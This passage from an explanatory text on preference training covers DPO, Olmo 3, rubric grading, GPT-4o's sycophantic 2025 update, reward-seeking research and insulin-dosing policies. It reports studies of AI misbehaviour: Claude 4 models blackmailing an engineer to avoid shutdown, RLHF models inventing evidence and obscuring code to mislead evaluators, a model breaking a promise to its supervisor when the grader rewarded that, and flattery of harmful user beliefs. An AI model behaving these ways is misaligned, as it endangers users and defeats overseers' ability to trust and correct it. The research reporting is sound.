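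DPO also usually trains on a fixed set of comparisons. Developers sample pairs of replies from a model after supervised fine-tuning and collect judgements on them before training. DPO therefore shares the weakness of the Atari policies whose comparisons stopped early, and it can over-optimise much as RLHF does. Developers can collect new pairs from the updated policy and train again, but this loses some of the simplicity that made DPO attractive.

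Many developers reuse public comparisons between replies that another model wrote. In this case, Rafailov's team recommends first training the developer's own model to imitate the preferred replies, then using the result as the reference policy, so that the reference is closer to the model that wrote the replies.

For Z to cancel, both replies must also start from the same prompt. Two patients' courses of treatment start from different states, which complicates DPO for sequences of actions.

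### Models as raters

DPO removes the reward model but still requires choices between replies. In 2022, Anthropic's Constitutional AI gave part of this work to a language model. The researchers wrote a list of principles in plain English. A model answered harmful requests, criticised its answers against a principle and rewrote them, and the researchers trained it on the rewritten versions. A model then compared pairs of replies and chose the one that better fitted a given principle. These choices replaced human judgements of harmlessness in training the reward model, while people continued to judge helpfulness.

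This approach is much cheaper than paying raters, and it spares people from reading harmful text. Anyone can also read a written principle and object to it, whereas the raters in Anthropic's earlier work applied their own ideas of "harmful". But a principle does not settle every case, and in the remaining cases the judging model relies on tendencies it learned in training. It may favour long answers, for instance, and its bias will be far more consistent than that of a group of people, so its errors do not average out.

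Anthropic's principles have since grown into a document of about 20,000 words. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model Claude. On the Lawfare podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discussed its use in supervised learning and reinforcement learning.

### Preference pairs in an open recipe

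Few developers publish enough to show what preference data contribute, but the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the training data and code for Olmo 3, along with the model from every stage of training (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025). Olmo 3 comes in sizes of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Its two main versions are Think, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. After pretraining, both go through supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

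For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, the supervised stage used about 2.3 million examples, many of them worked solutions written by other models. DPO used 200,000 pairs of replies, which no person compared. The researchers took the preferred reply from Qwen3 32B, a strong model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and the rejected reply from Qwen3 0.6B, a version with about one-fiftieth of the parameters. They assumed that the larger model's reply was better. For Instruct, they added pairs that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had judged.

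In the last stage of training, a program checks answers where possible and rewards the correct ones. In mathematics, the reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. Code has to pass tests, and replies have to follow instructions such as a word limit. Ordinary conversation has no such check, so a language model scores those replies between 0 and 1.

The algorithm builds on group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which omits PPO's value function. The policy generates several replies to one prompt, and the group's average reward is subtracted from each reply's reward. If correct replies score 1, wrong ones score 0, and two of eight are correct, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the correct replies more likely with a weight of 0.75 and the wrong ones less likely with a weight of 0.25. If all eight are correct or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero,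 so the program drops the prompt.

Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty and report that this did not cause over-optimisation. A checker that compares an answer with the known solution has fewer errors for the language model to exploit than a reward model does. However, when the team trained only on precise instructions, scores on those rose but a judge model rated the conversation lower. Mixing in other tasks prevented this.

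The table shows the 32-billion-parameter models' scores after each stage. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers their replies over a reference model's, with a correction for length.

| Test | Instruct: supervised | Instruct: DPO | Instruct: RL | Think: supervised | Think: DPO | Think: RL | Think: longer RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.2 | 23.3 | 57.9 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
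| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 35.4 | 49.6 | 54.7 | 75.8 | 81.9 | 83.5 | 83.3 |
| IFBench (precise instructions) | 29.7 | 36.3 | 39.7 | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 79.0 | 81.9 | 80.9 | 85.3 | 85.2 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

DPO improved conversation most, but it also improved mathematics and programming, which have little to do with taste. Reinforcement learning then raised scores on checkable tasks and lowered those for conversation. In the longer Think run, of 2,300 steps instead of 750, the conversation score fell back to 69.1, its level before DPO.

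The stages build on one another, so the table cannot show what each would do alone. In a separate test on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, the average over ten benchmarks was 70.1 after supervised fine-tuning. Adding only DPO raised it to 72.7, only reinforcement learning to 71.9, and both to 74.1. Each figure comes from a single evaluation run.

Another experiment shows that pairs helped because a model can learn from the difference between two replies even when the better one is no longer good enough to copy. The researchers trained an earlier 7-billion-parameter model, which averaged 70.3, to imitate the preferred replies. Its average fell to 64.5, probably because those replies were worse than the examples it had already learned from. DPO on the same replies, each paired with one from the weak model, raised the average to 72.9.

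The contrast between the preferred and rejected replies has to be large. When the team updated an older set of comparisons with stronger models and a stronger judge, the new pairs worked no better than the old ones, because nearly all the replies were good. Results improved once the team included weak models among the candidates and always used the worst reply as the rejected one.

Scores for conversation and logic puzzles stopped improving at roughly 75,000 to 100,000 preference pairs, and training on more pairs had no effect or made them worse. Scores for competition mathematics kept improving. The researchers therefore treated the number of pairs as a setting to tune.

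The pairs also favoured longer replies. In a fifth of the pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, the preferred reply was at least 538 tokens longer than the other. For Instruct, the team limited the difference to 100 tokens in the conversational data. This lowered mathematics scores after DPO, but the more concise model gained more from reinforcement learning and ended up performing better.

DPO also takes less compute than reinforcement learning, the stage that follows it. For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, reinforcement learning used 20 machines to generate replies and 8 to train on them, whereas DPO uses replies already stored in a file.

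Developers have not settled on whether DPO or reinforcement learning should come first. According to *Represented but misread* (2026), the open model Apertus 1.5 goes through reinforcement learning first and DPO afterwards. In Olmo 3, reinforcement learning eroded earlier gains in conversation, which is one possible argument for putting DPO last, but neither project has compared the two orders on the same model. The five models in Ai2's newest suite, described in *Introducing Olmicro* (November 2026), have had neither kind of training, so they offer no further evidence.

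### Rubrics for work without a right answer

A program can check a sum, but not a legal memo or a treatment plan. For such work, developers increasingly use rubrics, lists of criteria with points for each. A rubric for a memo might award points for naming the relevant clause and subtract some for inventing a case. A language model can then apply the rubric to thousands of replies, and each reply's total serves as its reward. Unlike a comparison, each score comes with reasons that people can inspect.

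Using a rubric also partly returns to hand-written rewards, because someone has to choose the criteria and how many points each is worth. Cheng's team objected to this kind of choice in the chemotherapy reward.

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how well rubric scoring and pairwise comparison each capture expert judgement. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to answer 30 realistic legal tasks, such as redrafting a clause in a client's favour, at three levels of quality. Practising lawyers then gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 pairwise judgements. Other legal experts had written the rubrics specifically for these tasks.

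| Measure | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order (1 is perfect, 0 is none) | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Share of individual judgements that favoured the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |

The comparisons also took less than half as long. The same pattern appeared when language models did the grading. The second row of the table shows that a single comparison was still wrong about a third of the time, and that much of the advantage came from combining many.

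The result depends on the assumption that the prompts produced better and worse answers. Yang's team chose this design because law has no independent measure of quality, since a strong brief can lose if the facts of the case are unfavourable. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience found the differences realistic, but a rubric could still score badly in this test because it rewarded a quality the prompts had not changed.

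The experiment also covered only evaluation, and no model was trained. Yang and colleagues cite other work in which policies trained on rubrics followed instructions better than policies trained with preference-based reward models. Both findings can hold because the criteria in a rubric for following instructions are easy to state in advance, while lawyers may recognise a persuasive argument without being able to specify its content beforehand.

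### Training on reasons

Comparisons, rubrics and checks all assess what a model does in situations that the training data cover. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a failure outside those situations. In fictional tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models acted as agents with tools such as e-mail, and sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in training. Most of the data meant to make the models helpful and harmless was RLHF data from ordinary chats without tool use.

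The team first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 demonstrations in which an assistant faced a similar temptation and resisted it, but this reduced the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Selecting the examples with the reward model from Anthropic's RLHF worked even less well. The team suspects this reward model, like Claude itself at the time, evaluated such situations poorly.

Changing the explanations made a much bigger difference. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. The team then achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, using a very different dataset in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice. The resulting model also behaved better in a broader set of tests. The rate was 19% without the last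 step of preparing this dataset, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely.

Kutasov and colleagues also used pretraining-style training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. Training on a large set of these reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a smaller model, the benefit persisted through later reinforcement learning.

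These results come from one company's models and a limited set of tests, and the researchers do not fully understand why the documents work. They also do not expect the method to stop a model from learning to exploit a faulty reward. The method therefore supplements rewards and preferences rather than replacing them.

The same work is one of the few recent disclosures about preference data at a leading laboratory. It confirms that Anthropic uses a reward model for RLHF and combines documents, supervised examples and reinforcement learning in varied settings. It does not report how many human comparisons the reward model learned from, who made them or how much weight those comparisons have relative to other rewards. After a ChatGPT update went wrong in April 2025, OpenAI described one use of its users' ratings. InstructGPT's report in 2022 gave the number of prompts, the raters' nationalities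 and how often the raters agreed, so outsiders knew more about the role of human preferences then than they do now.

### Infertility care: two measures of a good plan

Medical researchers have taken up the same training methods. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Paradox of Medical Large Language Models in Infertility Care*, used 8,201 records from a hospital in Chengdu, China. A model with 8 billion parameters was given details such as age, hormone levels and medical history. It had to name the type of infertility, give a diagnosis, and choose the treatment, the drug regimen for stimulating the ovaries and the starting dose, explaining its reasoning.

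The researchers began with supervised fine-tuning on the hospital's decisions. A language model had written the explanations for these, guided by six cases that expert doctors had prepared. The team then trained the resulting model further, either by DPO or by GRPO. For DPO, the recorded decision was always the preferred answer and the supervised model's own answer was always the rejected one, so no doctor compared the two. For GRPO, the reward was a weighted sum:

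reward = 0.2 × type + 0.3 × treatment + 0.3 × regimen + 0.2 × dose.

Each part of the score was 1 for agreement with the record. A dose earned full marks if it was within 25 international units (IU) of the recorded dose and half marks if it was within 50 IU. The diagnosis and the explanation did not count towards the score.

| Agreement with the hospital's records | Supervised | DPO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
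| Type of infertility | 92.6% | 92.2% | 92.6% |
| Treatment | 73.8% | 75.0% | 76.5% |
| Drug regimen | 63.7% | 60.9% | 62.4% |
| At least one recorded diagnosis | 87.5% | 41.3% | 89.4% |
| All recorded diagnoses | 16.1% | 4.6% | 20.3% |
| Average error in dose (IU) | 43.9 | 45.1 | 44.9 |

GRPO did best overall, but on the three choices at the top of the table its average lead over supervised training was less than half a percentage point. That average combines gains for some treatments with losses for others. Among patients who had received standard ICSI, in which a technician injects a single sperm into an egg, the model chose correctly for 52 of 96, down from 61. For embryo testing for single-gene diseases, it chose correctly for 10 of 16 patients, up from 7.

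The model's diagnoses collapsed after DPO. Liu and colleagues suspect noisy or ambiguous training data, and how they built the preference pairs may also have contributed. In 300 of the 1,678 cases, the supervised model had chosen the recorded treatment and regimen, yet DPO still treated its answer as the worse one. Both answers made the same decisions in those cases, so DPO could only train the model on other differences between them, such as wording.

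Doctors then reviewed 100 cases without knowing where each answer came from. They rated the supervised model above the GRPO model for reasoning (4.17 against 4.08) and for the feasibility of the treatment (4.21 against 4.09). These differences were small but statistically significant. The doctors found no significant difference in diagnostic accuracy, and they noticed invented content less often in the GRPO model's answers (15.0% against 18.6%). When they chose the best of three answers, the gap was much wider:

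| Source of the answer | Share of choices |
|---|---|
| Supervised model | 51.2% |
| GRPO model | 26.2% |
| The hospital's original decision | 22.7% |

The panel did not see DPO's answers, so the study does not show what doctors think of a model trained on preference pairs. One likely reason for GRPO's weaker reasoning is that its reward covered only the final decisions, so training could change the explanations without penalty as long as the decisions matched the record.

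Liu's team describes the result as a conflict between accuracy and doctors' trust, where "accuracy" means agreement with the hospital's original decisions. The panel liked those decisions least, so a model that copied the records perfectly would have scored 100% on the automatic tests and might still have lost most of the comparisons. The doctors' choices are also an imperfect standard, because a clear explanation can make a plan look better than it is. Neither measure included pregnancies or complications such as overstimulated ovaries.

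## The ChatGPT update of April 2025 that flattered its users

The doctors in the infertility study chose between treatment plans without seeing how the patients fared. ChatGPT's users can likewise rate a reply thumbs-up or thumbs-down before acting on it. In April 2025, OpenAI added a reward based on these ratings to the training of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. Four days after it started releasing the updated model, OpenAI began withdrawing it because the model had become sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users or praised them when it should have corrected them.

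### The update and its withdrawal

OpenAI trains its updates by reinforcement learning on several rewards at once, including rewards for correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update combined the new reward with fresher data and changes to the model's memory of its users. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

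A shift in weights can have this effect even if no single reward changes. Suppose the main reward scores an honest reply 1 point above a flattering one, and the users' ratings score the flattering reply 2 points above the honest one. The honest reply wins by 0.4 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, but loses by 0.2 with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Neither of OpenAI's two statements gives the real weights or reports an experiment that removed one change at a time, so it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

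The updated model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test reported by Bloomberg, in which a user posed as someone with an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

OpenAI had checked the model in several ways before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests on fixed sets of prompts | Generally good |
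| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new model |
| Hands-on testing by experienced staff | Some worried about its tone, and some said it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm done by malicious users, so OpenAI had to weigh favourable numbers against a few testers' impressions. It relied on the numbers, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

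The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

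In its fuller statement of 2 May, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a release even when the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to testers' impressions, sometimes invite volunteers to try a model early, and announce small updates along with their known limitations.

### How a slight preference grows

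Raters do not need to like flattery much for training to produce a lot of it. Suppose they compare a reply that agrees with a user's false claim with one that corrects it, and choose the agreeing reply 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the agreeing reply scores log(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, more than the correction. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of strength β then multiplies the odds of agreement by

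exp(0.2/β) ≈ (0.55/0.45)^(1/β).

The table shows how often the best policy agrees with the false claim if the reference policy does so in 20% of its replies. For simplicity, we assume the replies differ in no other way.

| β | Raters choose agreement 55% of the time | Raters choose agreement 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 14% |
| 0.1 | 65% | 3% |
| 0.05 | 93% | 0.4% |

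A lean of five points in either direction decides whether strong optimisation makes agreement almost universal or nearly eliminates it.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, proved a general version of this result. If a share p of the reference policy's replies agree with the false claim, training changes that share by

p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z,

where m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies, m₀ the average over correcting ones and Z the average over all replies. For β = 0.1 in the first column of the table, this gives 0.16 × 6.44 / 2.29 = 0.45, which takes the share from 20% to 65%. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference policy hardly ever agrees with such claims, so a model that already answers firmly changes much less.

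The highest-scoring replies dominate these averages because exp(r/β) grows so fast. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing replies score 0 and the other 1% are persuasive enough to score 3. Corrections score far higher on average. Training makes agreement rarer when β is 1 but more common when β is 0.25, because the persuasive 1% then outweigh everything else.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a reply, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n sampling made the model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts.

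They also derived the smallest penalty that stops agreement from increasing. In the 55% example, this is a deduction of 0.2 for agreeing with a false claim, which cancels the raters' bias. They did not test this penalty in training. It needs a program that recognises agreement with a false claim, and a policy could learn to exploit that program's mistakes too.

### What raters reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for a bias towards sycophancy in 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected to train a helpful assistant. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. The researchers fitted a logistic model to predict the rater's choice from these features. Agreement with the user was consistently among the best predictors, although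 no feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favored truthful replies, which works against sycophancy when the user is wrong.

Optimisation had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model for Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant of 2023, to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt users' wrong answers. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model increasingly praised work that users said they liked and repeated their mistakes more often. The model was already somewhat sycophantic before reinforcement learning, so pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed.

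The researchers also tested 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the error usually scored higher than the persuasive reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Crowdworkers without internet access also chose the truthful reply less reliably as the misconceptions became harder, although they were judging replies to someone else's mistake.

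In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) distinguished sycophancy from agreeing with a user who is right. They graded replies in three sets of human comparisons by how strongly each agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was sound. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which raters preferred the more agreeable reply, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

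| Comparisons | Raters | Gap, all claims | Gap, mistaken claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's data | Paid workers acting as users | +10.6 points | +3.4 points |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing models | +8.6 points | +23.4 points |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, recruited to study differing values | +1.5 points | −2.3 points |

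The overall preference for agreement was weak, and it was often strongest where the user was right. The datasets differ much more in the last column. Shapira and colleagues had conjectured that the bias is worst when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the replies, because someone with a misconception tends to prefer replies that share it. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts, as do ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up. The datasets also differ in their topics and instructions, so the comparison does not prove the conjecture.

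### More convincing without being more correct

Raters can also reward a wrong answer even when they aren't hoping to hear it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) paid people to find the right answer and measured whether RLHF made this harder.

In one task, a model with 7 billion parameters answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The researchers trained it with PPO on one of two reward models, fitted either to Chatbot Arena comparisons or to people's judgements of similar arguments. In the other task, a model of the same size wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed the two simplest tests in a benchmark. Using two simple tests imitated human checking, since evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 per program.

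The team then had 35 experienced readers spend up to 3 minutes on each answer and 10 students with programming experience spend up to 10 minutes on each program. The evaluators did not know which outputs came from the trained model.

| Measure, before and after RLHF | Questions, Chatbot Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share that evaluators approved | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
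| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that evaluators accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly changed. When answering questions, the trained models invented more plausible evidence and contradicted themselves less when defending a wrong answer. On programming tasks, they wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators had to rely on their own simple tests. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests, but its error was easy to find.

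Evaluators spent at least as long on the trained models' work, so carelessness does not explain the result. More time or better tools might have helped them, and the study used small models. But developers of such a model would have seen approval rise and could easily have concluded that the model was improving.

### Flattery in 2026 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also tested 14 models on 3,298 messages, each written to invite undeserved agreement with the user's claim. Placing a profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. An earlier conversation that revealed someone's personality also raised it, even when that person was not the user. Long, impersonal analytical text lowered it slightly.

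As part of its response to the incident, OpenAI promised more personalisation. It mainly meant letting users choose how ChatGPT behaves, which is different from giving the model a profile of them. But OpenAI had also seen that memory of a user made sycophancy worse in some cases.

### Learning to please the grader

Flattery and persuasive errors both raise a model's reward without achieving what the developers intended. A model could learn a more general strategy of working out what the grader rewards and doing that, whatever the task. Researchers call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because a reward-seeking model behaves as the developers intended whenever the grader rewards that behaviour.

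Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate the two. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards double quotation marks in computer code and users who prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The type of quotation mark doesn't affect how the code runs, so if each copy adopts the style its grader is supposed to reward, the model is favouring the grader over the users.

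The team applied this test to four stages of one reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, before any safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, models from later stages sided more with the grader against users and against OpenAI's leadership. The balance changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

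Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Stage of training | Documents: grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

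The late model was therefore more honest than the other model when honesty was supposed to earn reward, but much less honest when it was not. An evaluation that visibly rewards honesty would have made the late model look safe. The evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short coding tasks, and the documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

The same uncertainty affects tests of newer models. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But 41% to 51% of Astra's samples included a mention that it might be under evaluation. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

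More varied training may make reward-seeking more likely. A trick that works in only one of 100 equally common environments earns reward in 1% of training episodes, while reward-seeking, which means working out what the grader rewards, can earn reward in all of them. In the toy mathematical model of *Physics of RL*, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate by the end if training is varied enough. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) likewise predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more variety favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

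If this is right, varied training has a drawback as well as a benefit. In Olmo 3, mixing in other tasks kept the model from getting worse at conversation as it learned to follow precise instructions. But the same variety could increase the reward for a general habit of pleasing graders.

### Whether a better signal would be enough

A defender of preference learning could say that OpenAI simply chose a bad signal. A user who gives a thumbs-up sees only one reply and has no other to compare it with. Some evidence supports this defence. The Community Alignment comparisons showed almost no preference for agreement, so careful recruitment and instructions may help. When Wen and colleagues rewarded their models for true correctness instead, the models improved at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled evaluators far less often.

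But comparisons did not reliably prevent the problem either. Seeing a second reply helps only if the rater can tell which one is better. Sharma and colleagues found the bias in comparisons, and Wen's team got misleading answers from a model trained using a reward model based on Chatbot Arena comparisons. OpenAI's A/B tests can include side-by-side choices between replies as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the tests of the April update looked favourable.

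Replacing human raters does not solve the problem by itself. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from a language model, which graded with rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The trained model agreed inappropriately 2.95 points more often than models whose rubrics played down the same values. The researchers had picked values likely to cause this, and randomly chosen values increased inappropriate agreement in some cases and reduced it in others. Højmark's results suggest that even training focused on capabilities, where programs can check much of the work, may teach a model to try to satisfy the grader.

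The defence is therefore right that comparisons are not the cause, but a better signal is often unavailable. Wen's team could reward correctness because every question had a known answer. Nobody has a known answer for a user who asks whether to leave a job or confront a relative, and the user judges the reply before seeing the consequences. OpenAI's plan to weight long-term satisfaction would let more of those consequences inform the judgement, but by then many other events will have affected how the user feels, and someone who followed bad advice may never learn what better advice would have achieved. A patient who rates a nerve stimulator by immediate comfort can likewise approve a setting that later proves to be against their interest.

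## Insulin dosing: a patient's goals within safe limits

People with type 1 diabetes can judge their treatment better than ChatGPT's users can judge its advice, because a glucose sensor shows the effect of an insulin dose within hours and many patients have adjusted their own doses for years. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (Emerson, James and colleagues, 2025) describes PAINT (Preference Adaptation for INsulin control in T1D), a method for training a dosing policy on patients' judgements. The patient's goals can change the doses, but a penalty keeps the policy close to another policy trained only for safety. The researchers tested PAINT on simulated patients and used formulas in place of patients' judgements.

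### Sensor, pump and slow insulin

In type 1 diabetes, the immune system destroys the cells that make insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so patients need insulin for life. Too little insulin lets glucose rise, which damages blood vessels over years, while too much causes hypoglycaemia (low blood glucose), which can make a person lose consciousness the same day. The usual target range is 70 to 180 milligrams of glucose per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and doctors call the share of time a patient spends in it "time in range".

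In an automated insulin delivery system, a sensor under the skin measures glucose in the fluid between cells, typically every one to five minutes (Jia and Liu, 2026, *Continuous glucose monitoring, automated insulin delivery, and remote care in adolescents*). An algorithm uses the readings to calculate a dose, and a pump delivers it under the skin. The dose affects the next readings, so the system forms a loop.

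Glucose is hard to control because insulin acts slowly. PAINT estimates how much insulin is still active with a formula from Loop, an open-source dosing system. In this formula, a dose has its strongest effect after 55 minutes and stops acting after four hours. Only about 12% of the effect has occurred after half an hour, and about 24% remains after two hours. Suppose a controller measures high glucose and gives one unit, then gives another every half hour because glucose has changed little, until it has given four. Just after the last dose, about 2.9 of the four units have yet to act. This buildup is called insulin stacking, and the pump cannot remove insulin it has already delivered.

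Meals add carbohydrate faster than insulin can act. Most commercial systems therefore automate only the background (basal) insulin and rely on the user to announce each meal, according to *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (Ibrahim, Beneyto and colleagues, 2026). Users often misjudge the carbohydrates or forget to enter them. The paper reviews 69 studies of algorithms that try to detect meals without announcements. The typical algorithm detected 88% of meals, and 7% of its alarms were false. A false alarm can lead to insulin for a meal that nobody ate. Detection usually took 25 to 40 minutes. If an algorithm detects a meal after 30 minutes and doses at once, the insulin peaks 85 minutes after the patient started eating, while the carbohydrates peak after about 40 minutes in PAINT's formula.

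### Why PAINT does not ask for comparisons

Suppose a patient compares two days and prefers Tuesday because glucose fell to 60 mg/dL on Monday afternoon. PAINT's records contain a reading and a dose about every three minutes, so the four hours before the fall include some 80 background doses as well as the insulin for lunch. The patient's answer shows that Monday was worse, but not which dose caused the fall. Emerson and colleagues reject pairwise comparison for this reason. They also want patients to be able to express how strongly they feel, which a choice between two days does not record.

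The argument is weaker for short clips. A patient could compare two moments by their glucose readings alone. Reinforcement learning could then trace a bad reading back to an earlier dose, as it traced later harms to earlier moves in the Atari games. Emerson and colleagues did not test PAINT against a version trained on comparisons, so the size of PAINT's advantage is unknown.

PAINT uses *reward sketching*, a technique from robotics in which raters watch a video and draw a line showing how close the robot is to its goal. A patient sees a chart of past glucose readings, meals and insulin doses, and draws a line beneath it between −1 (strongly against the goal) and +1 (strongly in line with it). The line gives each three-minute step it covers its own label. Patients can mark the periods when their glucose was where they wanted it, without knowing how to achieve that. If they do know, they can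 mark good and bad doses instead.

A neural network learns to predict these labels. Its loss is

loss = average of (r̂(s, a) − r)²,

where s is the patient's state, a the dose, r the height of the drawn line and r̂ the network's prediction. During training, the researchers drew equal numbers of examples from ten bands of reward, so that common scores did not crowd out rare ones.

Unlike Bradley-Terry scores, the predictions have a fixed zero and a fixed scale. But patients have to use the scale consistently, which they wouldn't need to do if they were only making comparisons. A 0.5 drawn under Monday's readings has to mean the same as a 0.5 drawn under Friday's.

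### From a drawn line to a dose

The trained reward model labels the rest of the patient's records, and a policy then learns from them by offline reinforcement learning. Training maximises the average, over the recorded states, of

λ Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − π_safe(s))².

Here π(s) is the dose the new policy gives in state s, and π_safe(s) is the dose the safe policy would give. Q predicts the total future reward after a dose. The discount factor is 0.999 per step, so a reward four hours later keeps about 92% of its weight, and Q still reflects insulin's slow effects.

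The objective comes from TD3+BC, an existing offline algorithm whose second term penalises doses that differ from the recorded ones. Emerson and colleagues first use the original version to train the safe policy on a standard measure of glucose risk. They then start from that policy, replace the recorded dose in the penalty with the safe policy's dose, and train on the patient's labels.

The number λ is the patient's slider. Suppose each extra unit of insulin raises Q by a constant amount q. A policy that gives d units more than the safe policy gains λqd and pays d², and the best choice is

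d = λq / 2.

At λ = 0 the patient gets the safe policy's dose, and doubling λ doubles the departure from it.

The squared penalty works much like the KL penalty in language models. If two policies drew their doses from bell curves with the same fixed standard deviation v, the KL divergence between them would be d²/(2v²), where d is the gap between the average doses. The squared penalty is therefore a KL penalty for policies of this kind. Because λ multiplies the reward while β multiplies the penalty, a patient who raises λ does what a developer does by lowering β.

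PAINT's penalty differs from the KL penalty used for language models in two ways that matter for safety. A KL penalty rules out replies that the reference policy never gives, but PAINT's penalty is finite for every dose, so a large enough predicted reward can outweigh it for any dose the pump can deliver. PAINT also applies its penalty only in recorded states, whereas developers of language models apply the KL penalty to replies that the new policy writes. If the new doses bring the patient into an unfamiliar state, training will not have compared the two policies there.

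### Three virtual patients

Emerson and colleagues measured risk with the Magni function,

risk(g) = 10 × [3.5506 × ((ln g)^0.8353 − 3.7932)]²,

where g is the glucose level in mg/dL and ln is the natural logarithm. The reward for safety is minus this risk.

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Risk |
|---|---|
| 54 | 48 |
| 70 | 25 |
| 100 | 6 |
| 140 | 0 |
| 180 | 3.5 |
| 250 | 18 |
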